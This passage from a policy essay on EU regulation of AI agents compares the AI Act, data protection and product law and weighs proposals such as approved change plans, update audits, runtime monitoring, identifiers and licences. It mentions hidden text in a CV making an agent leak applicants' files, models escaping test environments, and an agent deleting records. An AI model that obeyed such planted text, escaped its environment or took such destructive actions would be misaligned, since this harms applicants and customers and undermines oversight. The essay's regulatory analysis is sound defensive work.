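Medical software is an exception even if that claim is right. Some simple medical apps are in the lowest risk class, which manufacturers assess themselves. Because these apps don't need an independent assessment, they aren't high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, but they must still meet the safety requirements for medical devices before sale.

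The claim is much stronger for agents that companies sell only to other businesses. The GDPR requires the customer to assess risky processing of personal data in advance, including the risk of discrimination. The AI Act's prohibitions also apply, but they cover only a few particularly harmful practices. Outside special sectors such as medicine, no EU law generally requires the vendor of such an agent to check before sale whether its normal operation will harm people.

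A short duty to consider foreseeable harm to outsiders would be easier to justify than extending the high-risk rules to every agent. The case for leaving this gap open is that most office software can't injure anyone, a full safety assessment for every scheduling tool would cost a lot and prevent little harm, and business customers can negotiate guarantees. But rejected applicants have no contract with the vendor, and the harm they suffer is usually the kind that the Product Liability Directive excludes.

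### The office agent under the other laws

The table shows which laws would help with four different failures. In the last row, the vendor has also sold its agent to families.

| Failure | Cyber Resilience Act | General product safety | Product liability | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a CV makes the agent leak applicants' files | Yes, if customers install it | No | No | Yes |
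| Old notes make the agent rank women lower | No | No | No | Yes |
| The agent misreads an instruction and deletes the retailer's stock records | No | No | No | Only if they contain personal data |
| A family's agent deletes a medical reminder, and the user falls ill | No | Yes, if the law covers software | Yes | Possibly |

The third failure could be the most expensive, but none of these laws helps the retailer much. The retailer would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may limit the vendor's liability.

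For the unfair rankings, data protection law is particularly useful if the vendor has excluded hiring from the agent's intended purpose. The data protection authority can order each retailer to stop using the notes, and it doesn't first have to decide whether the agent is high-risk or who its provider is. If the vendor hosts the agent, the authority can also issue the vendor an order about the data it processes for those retailers.

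However, if the agent runs on the customers' own machines and the vendor never handles their data, the authority faces the same problem as under the AI Act and has to deal with each retailer separately.

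## Proposals for supervising agents beyond the product model

The order against the office agent in September 2028 comes only after the agent has treated many applicants unfairly. Critics of the AI Act want supervisors to notice changes in an agent's behaviour earlier, and some doubt that product law can achieve this. The European Commission thinks its existing tools are enough. The proposals range from better technical standards to licences for companies that run powerful agents.

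### Whether the law needs changing

In September 2026, after models from several companies escaped their test environments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. According to Soares, a Commission spokesperson responded that Brussels had "everything in place" to make AI companies keep their models secure. The spokesperson was talking about the most advanced models, which the AI Office has supervised with full powers since August. Whether authorities can police ordinary office agents is a separate question that nobody can test before the high-risk rules apply.

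Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, agrees that the legal powers exist, but he told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, the three civil society groups behind the open letter on full enforcement, take much the same position. According to Uuk, they also want the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

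Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that restricting a model's access to the market is one of the Act's strongest tools. But he pointed out that a provider can say it has shut that model down and now uses another. He wants regulators to clarify which precautions they can demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

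Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt make the most detailed criticism in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), arguing that the AI Act covers agents but fits them badly. Like the scholars cited by Nannini and colleagues, they object to the Act's assumption that a product is fixed and its risks are stable, because an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings.

The paper opens with an AI agent that Anthropic used to run a vending machine in its own offices. An improved version did much better there, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates why a good test result in one office may mean little in another.

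Gardhouse and Oueslati sort the problems into five areas. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether the EU would have to amend the AI Act to solve them.

| Area | Main gap | Amendment needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Robustness rules focus on technical backups and neglect objectives that shift gradually | No, a standard could cover this |
| Misuse | Agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties, and the listed attacks don't mention instructions hidden in web pages | Probably not, since the list includes inputs meant to make a model fail |
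| Privacy | Data rules assume that the provider has a finished data set before sale | Probably not, since data protection law applies during use |
| Equity | Private employers don't have to assess the effects on fundamental rights | Yes |
| Oversight | The rules assume that people can follow an agent's actions and stop or reverse them | Partly |

The equity concern also includes unequal access to agents, because well-resourced users benefit most. That may be a serious social problem, but addressing it is hardly a product inspector's job.

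Gardhouse and Oueslati propose two remedies that would not require amending the law. First, the harmonised standards should explain how the rules on oversight, data and accuracy apply to agents. Second, the AI Office should tell model providers what to do about foreseeable uses of their models in agents, loss of control, and harm that arises only when agents interact. In the full paper, they add that the AI Office or another central body should pool the information that companies already report, and that regulators need ongoing information about how agents behave in use.

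The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Gardhouse and colleagues say explicitly that better drafting alone would not solve the monitoring problem, and they want regulators to have more expertise and computing power. Two of the three authors work at The Future Society, so their paper and the open letter are not entirely independent.

Some of their evidence for a bad fit is also dated. They cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses, but it appeared in March 2023, before the legislators had agreed on the Act and long before the Commission published its draft guidelines on classification. Classifying AI uses is difficult, but the share of unclear cases may now be lower.

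### Change plans approved in advance

Since December 2022, section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let a manufacturer that expects to change a medical device after sale submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan for changing AI software should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use, and a significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

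Article 43(4) of the AI Act also allows planned changes, but the vendor of a recruitment agent approves its own plan. Under the American approach, an outside reviewer would have to approve the vendor's plan for replacing the agent's model before the vendor could rely on it, so a weak plan would be rejected before it affected anyone. The reviewer might ask why the vendor compares results for men and women but not for older and younger applicants, or reject "current and future models" as a description.

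An approved plan could also save the vendor time. Suppose the vendor replaces the model four times a year and an outside review takes six weeks. Reviewing every replacement would take 24 weeks a year. With a plan, the review would take six weeks at the start, plus spot checks.

The EU would have to find those reviewers. Notified bodies currently have no role in recruitment systems, and few people know how to test agents. Vendors would pay fees and launch later.

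A harder problem is that the American procedure suits products with a narrow task. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Retraining a program that finds nodules in lung scans fits, because the task stays the same and doctors can establish the right answers. Giving the office agent a new language model, however, may change everything it does. Approved plans are therefore promising for an agent sold only to rank applicants, but much less so for a general assistant.

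They also don't cover the retailer's instructions. A plan could limit the influence of stored notes, but only if the vendor and the reviewer anticipated the notes.

### Supervising the company's update process

Manufacturers update the software on millions of cars. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies to new vehicles, vehicle regulators supervise the manufacturer's update process as well as the vehicle. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its *software update management system* before it can get a type of vehicle approved. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check at any time whether the manufacturer still meets the conditions.

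For each update, the manufacturer must identify the target vehicles and confirm that the update is compatible with them. It must also record whether the update affects anything the authority approved, adds functions or affects other systems needed for safe driving. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. Identification numbers link the approved systems to their software, so an inspector can check whether a car is running an approved version.

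An auditor could supervise the office agent's vendor in a similar way. The auditor might pick ten recent updates and ask who approved each one, which tests the vendor ran and which customers received the update. This would quickly expose a vendor that lets its agent switch to the supplier's newest model without testing it. It could also help in cases like the hospital's four connected AI systems, because the first system's vendor would have to ask how its update affects the others.

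Much of this is possible under current law. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for managing modifications. Recruitment agents still lack an outside auditor, but Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other uses in Annex III. It must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies have the capacity. Parliament and the member states could object, but they wouldn't have to negotiate a new law.

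Audits cost small vendors more per customer, because a vendor with 20 customers needs nearly the same procedures as one with 2,000. The auditors could charge small vendors less or visit them less often, though a small vendor's agent can be just as unfair as a large vendor's.

An orderly process also doesn't guarantee a good result. Waymo updated all its affected vehicles, but the American regulator still had to ask a year later whether the update worked. Auditors who look only at paperwork would miss this, so they should repeat some of the vendor's tests.

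Drift is the other weak point, because a rule that applies to each update doesn't cover changes that happen without one. The vendor would also have to test at regular intervals, for example by examining copies of customers' agents every month. Schnurr's periodic review of cumulative changes could follow the same schedule.

### Conditions on running agents

Some proposals would regulate agents while they work. Nugteren wants agents to carry verifiable identifiers, so that investigators and other systems can establish which agents took part in an interaction. Independent organisations could certify properties such as an agent's tools, autonomy and data handling. Companies would also keep structured logs so that investigators could reconstruct what happened.

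Identifiers would help most with complaints. In the invented case, 11 women complained about seven retailers, and the authority had to ask each retailer which software it used. If every rejection email carried the agent's identifier, the authority could link the complaints as soon as the second one arrived. An identifier could also distinguish one retailer's copy from another's, which matters when only some copies have drifted.

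Some failures would be hard to explain even with better logs. Nugteren cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues on multi-agent systems. The best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to annotate the logs and marked 15 to 30% of the cases as uncertain. Newer models may well do better, but the human results suggest that some failures have no obvious single cause.

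Software can also check an agent's actions before they take effect. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy engine that continuously compares an agent's run with a risk budget set by the organisation. A person can approve or reject a proposed action, and a log records the decision.

Such checks can depend on the order of events, which fixed permissions usually can't. The office agent may need to read CVs, open the personnel database and send email, each of which is harmless in many tasks. A rule could let it do all three separately but block outgoing email once it has read a stranger's CV and opened personnel files in the same task. This would apply the Spanish data protection authority's advice automatically, whatever the manager typed.

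Gardhouse and colleagues point out that someone must specify the trigger for an automatic kill switch in advance, which is difficult when the agent meets new situations. Returning the agent to an earlier state works only if that state was safe, and some actions are irreversible. Article 14 requires a stop button or something similar, but pressing it doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending 300 rejection emails.

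For office work, delaying an agent's actions would solve much of this problem. If hiring software held every rejection for 24 hours, the vendor or the retailer using it could stop a bad batch before any applicant received it. An automatic rule could also suspend the agent if it queued five times as many rejections as usual. Applicants would hardly notice the delay. But waiting a day would make an agent useless for trading shares or defending a network.

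Continuous monitoring can take a lot of staff time even when the software is good. Suppose a vendor's agents carry out a million tasks a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90 of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks. That makes about 10,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Checking each alarm for three minutes would take more than 500 hours a day. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* makes the related point that human oversight is meaningful only if the software that decides when to ask a person is well calibrated.

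Privacy is the most serious objection to these conditions. As the same paper acknowledges, a log of what an agent did contains the data that the log is supposed to protect. A complete record of the office agent's work would include thousands of CVs, and authorities that received it continuously would be monitoring ordinary workplaces. The companies should therefore keep the full logs. Authorities could receive totals, such as the number of rejections and the share that managers overturned, and request individual records only when they had grounds for suspicion.

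Nugteren notes that the technology for identifiers and activity logs is at an early stage, and recommends pilots before the EU writes them into rules. That seems wise, since a badly chosen log format could stay in use for years. According to Uuk, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society, discussed agents in November 2026 as a possible topic for future work.

### Licences and direct duties

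Rules for vendors can't fully cover a retailer that gives an office agent a new use, or a company that builds a dangerous agent for itself. The EU could instead require anyone who runs a powerful agent to get a licence.

EU drone law already combines product rules with duties for users. Manufacturers must meet technical requirements and label most new drones with a class. Users must generally register, unless their drone is very light and has no camera. For riskier flights, they must either get authorisation from the aviation authority, based on a risk assessment, or file a declaration that they will follow a standard procedure. The authority can therefore restrict a dangerous use without taking the drone off the market.

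A similar law for agents might allow anyone to run a calendar assistant but require a licence for an agent that controls part of a power grid. The licence could specify which tools the agent may use, who is responsible for it and how quickly they must be able to stop it. The authority could suspend the licence if the company running the agent broke these conditions, even if the vendor had done nothing wrong.

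The law would have to define which agents count as powerful. Nugteren discusses a "Risk Jump", proposed by Yousefi and colleagues in 2025, under which a system with enough autonomy would automatically become high-risk whatever its purpose. Nugteren would consider both whether the agent can act on its own initiative long after an instruction and how sensitive its tools are. For example, access to a bank account is much more sensitive than the ability to query a search engine.

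Nugteren suggests that the Commission consider this principle when it adds high-risk uses under Article 7. But Article 7 covers only systems intended for the eight areas already in Annex III. A rule that applied in any area would require Parliament and the member states to amend the Act.

California and New York's laws on advanced AI instead impose the strictest duties according to the characteristics of the developer, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, so nobody has to classify each system by its purpose. However, these laws cover only large developers and may miss a small company with a very capable agent. They regulate the companies that develop AI, whereas a licence for running agents would also apply to those companies' customers.

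Licensing could create an enormous amount of work for officials. If 500,000 European companies needed a licence and each application took four hours to review, officials would spend two million hours on reviews, more than a year's work for 1,200 people. Checking whether companies followed the conditions would take additional time. Small companies would probably need consultants to apply.

An agent's power is also a poor predictor of the harm it will do. The office agent needs no exceptional abilities to reject 300 people unfairly, and a very capable research agent that can only read public papers may harm nobody. Licensing only the most powerful agents would therefore miss most cases like the retailer's. A licence makes sense for the few agents that could cause a disaster, but not for office software.

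Direct duties without a licence would suit ordinary companies better. A company that lets any agent deal with outsiders could be required to know which agents it runs, keep basic records, and be able to stop the agents and correct their mistakes. The retailer would owe these duties whether or not its manager had turned the agent into a recruitment system. An authority would still struggle to check thousands of retailers, but when somebody complained, it wouldn't first have to establish who had changed the agent's intended purpose.

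Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act requires too little of deployers even for high-risk systems, because it doesn't clearly require them to implement the oversight measures that providers design. This understates deployers' duties under the current text. The provider must describe those measures in its instructions, the deployer must follow the instructions, and Article 26(3) refers to deployers "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The criticism is stronger for agents outside the high-risk category, where these duties don't exist.

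### The case for keeping the product model

The product model lets a company meet one set of rules and sell in 27 countries. Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden's *Non-paper of FI, NL, PT, SE on the upcoming European Product Act* (2026) calls the product framework one of the cornerstones of the single market. The European Parliament's *A new legislative framework for products* (2025), a resolution adopted by 505 votes to 62, says the framework has made product law more consistent and effective.

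National licences could undo some of this. If the office agent's customers needed a different licence in each country, the vendor might have to change its software for each country. The single market is already less uniform in practice than in law. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026) reports that 62% of firms in a 2025 European Investment Bank survey called the EU market fragmented for their main product. This fragmentation is a reason to avoid adding more national rules.

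Product law also gives the authority a company to approach. The vendor's name is on the agent, and the vendor can correct a fault for every customer overnight. Under a system that relied mainly on deployers' duties, inspectors would have to go to 400 retailers, most of which can't change the software. Even when several companies share responsibility for a harm, it helps to have one that must respond to the authority's first inquiry.

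Self-assessment also costs less, which matters particularly to small providers. A company with five employees can assess its own recruitment agent, but it may not be able to afford an approved change plan, regular audits and continuous monitoring. Large competitors can spread these costs over more customers, so strict supervision could leave the market to a few of them. This argument has limits, because unfair rejections harm applicants, who never agreed to bear that harm for the benefit of small software companies.

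Defenders of the product model often say that authorities should enforce the existing rules before anyone writes new ones. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, concluded in April 2026 that the problems with market surveillance lie in enforcement rather than in the rules. Boledi (2026), writing for the industry association Orgalim, says that technology companies struggle with how rules interact and are enforced, not with a lack of them.

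Both were writing mainly about physical goods. The argument is convincing for those, since Ashton reports that authorities checked only 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024. More checks would also help with agents, but an inspector still can't order the vendor to meet requirements that don't apply to its agent. The argument is therefore stronger for the assessed recruitment agent than for the same software with hiring excluded.

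Some of the four designs are compatible with the product model. Approved change plans and audits would strengthen it, and the Commission could introduce some audits under its existing powers. Identifiers and logs could become product requirements. Only licences and general duties for those who run agents would go beyond the model.

### The planned European Product Act

The Commission is revising the general product rules on which the AI Act builds. Its European Product Act combines reviews of the New Legislative Framework, the market surveillance regulation and the rules on standards, and may take the form of more than one law. The Commission was due to present the proposal on 6 October 2026 (Tanti, 2026, *Online shopping shake-up*), but it is unclear whether it kept to that date. The proposal is not law, and the target for agreement is the last quarter of 2027, according to a roadmap from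 the EU-Japan Centre.

The public details come from a draft leaked in September, so the formal proposal may differ. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) describes a crackdown on illegal imports, with liability for online marketplaces, a new market surveillance fee and more centralised enforcement. Tanti adds that every imported product would need a legally responsible company in the EU. Marketplaces would have to check that a product has a digital passport or another record identifying its manufacturer, and keep illegal products from reappearing after removal.

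This is mainly a response to cheap parcels from China, and little of it deals with software that changes after sale. The Commission did find a related weakness when it evaluated the New Legislative Framework in 2022. The framework concentrates on the moment a product first enters the market, but a repaired or recycled product may need reassessment later. The Commission's concern there was the circular economy. Ashton's summary of the latest consultation lists its main themes as digital passports, circularity and conformity assessment bodies, not software updates.

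A digital passport, a kind of identity card for a product, could still help with agents. For the office agent, it could list the current model, the tools, the assessed uses and the date of the last test, and the vendor would update it with every release. An inspector could then see what had changed without first asking for the vendor's file. The passport wouldn't show whether one retailer's copy had drifted, and legislators would first have to decide that software needs one.

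The duty to stop products from reappearing addresses a problem similar to the one Pandit describes. In an EU check of online shops in 2025, six dangerous products reappeared after large platforms had removed them. A provider could likewise replace a banned model with a similar one under another name. To prevent this, the ban would have to describe the dangerous behaviour and require the provider to test the replacement for it.

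An EU market surveillance authority would probably matter more for agents than any of the rules for marketplaces. France has called for one, and industry groups support the idea if it doesn't take over all the work of national authorities. According to Ashton, Orgalim suggests that such an authority could check products sold to businesses, since national authorities concentrate on consumer goods. Agents for office work would be an obvious candidate for these checks. A central team could test one vendor's agents across many countries, but the EU would have to decide how to divide the work between the new authority and the AI Office.

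Orgalim also wants the definition of a product presenting a risk to include economic harm caused by non-compliance. This could cover some cases of lost company data, but not a coding agent that deletes a customer's files without breaching any requirement.

The planned fee would pay for little of this if it applies only to imported goods, because an agent that customers open in a browser never passes through customs.

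Some parts of the revision would also apply to agents more directly than others. The AI Act applies the market surveillance regulation directly to AI systems, so new powers in that regulation could reach agents without an amendment to the Act, unless legislators limited them to physical goods. The New Legislative Framework is mostly a template for other laws, so a better rule there on changes after sale would not bind the office agent's vendor until legislators also put it into the AI Act. Even if they agree on the revision on time, the high-risk rules for recruitment will probably start in December 2027 under the present framework.
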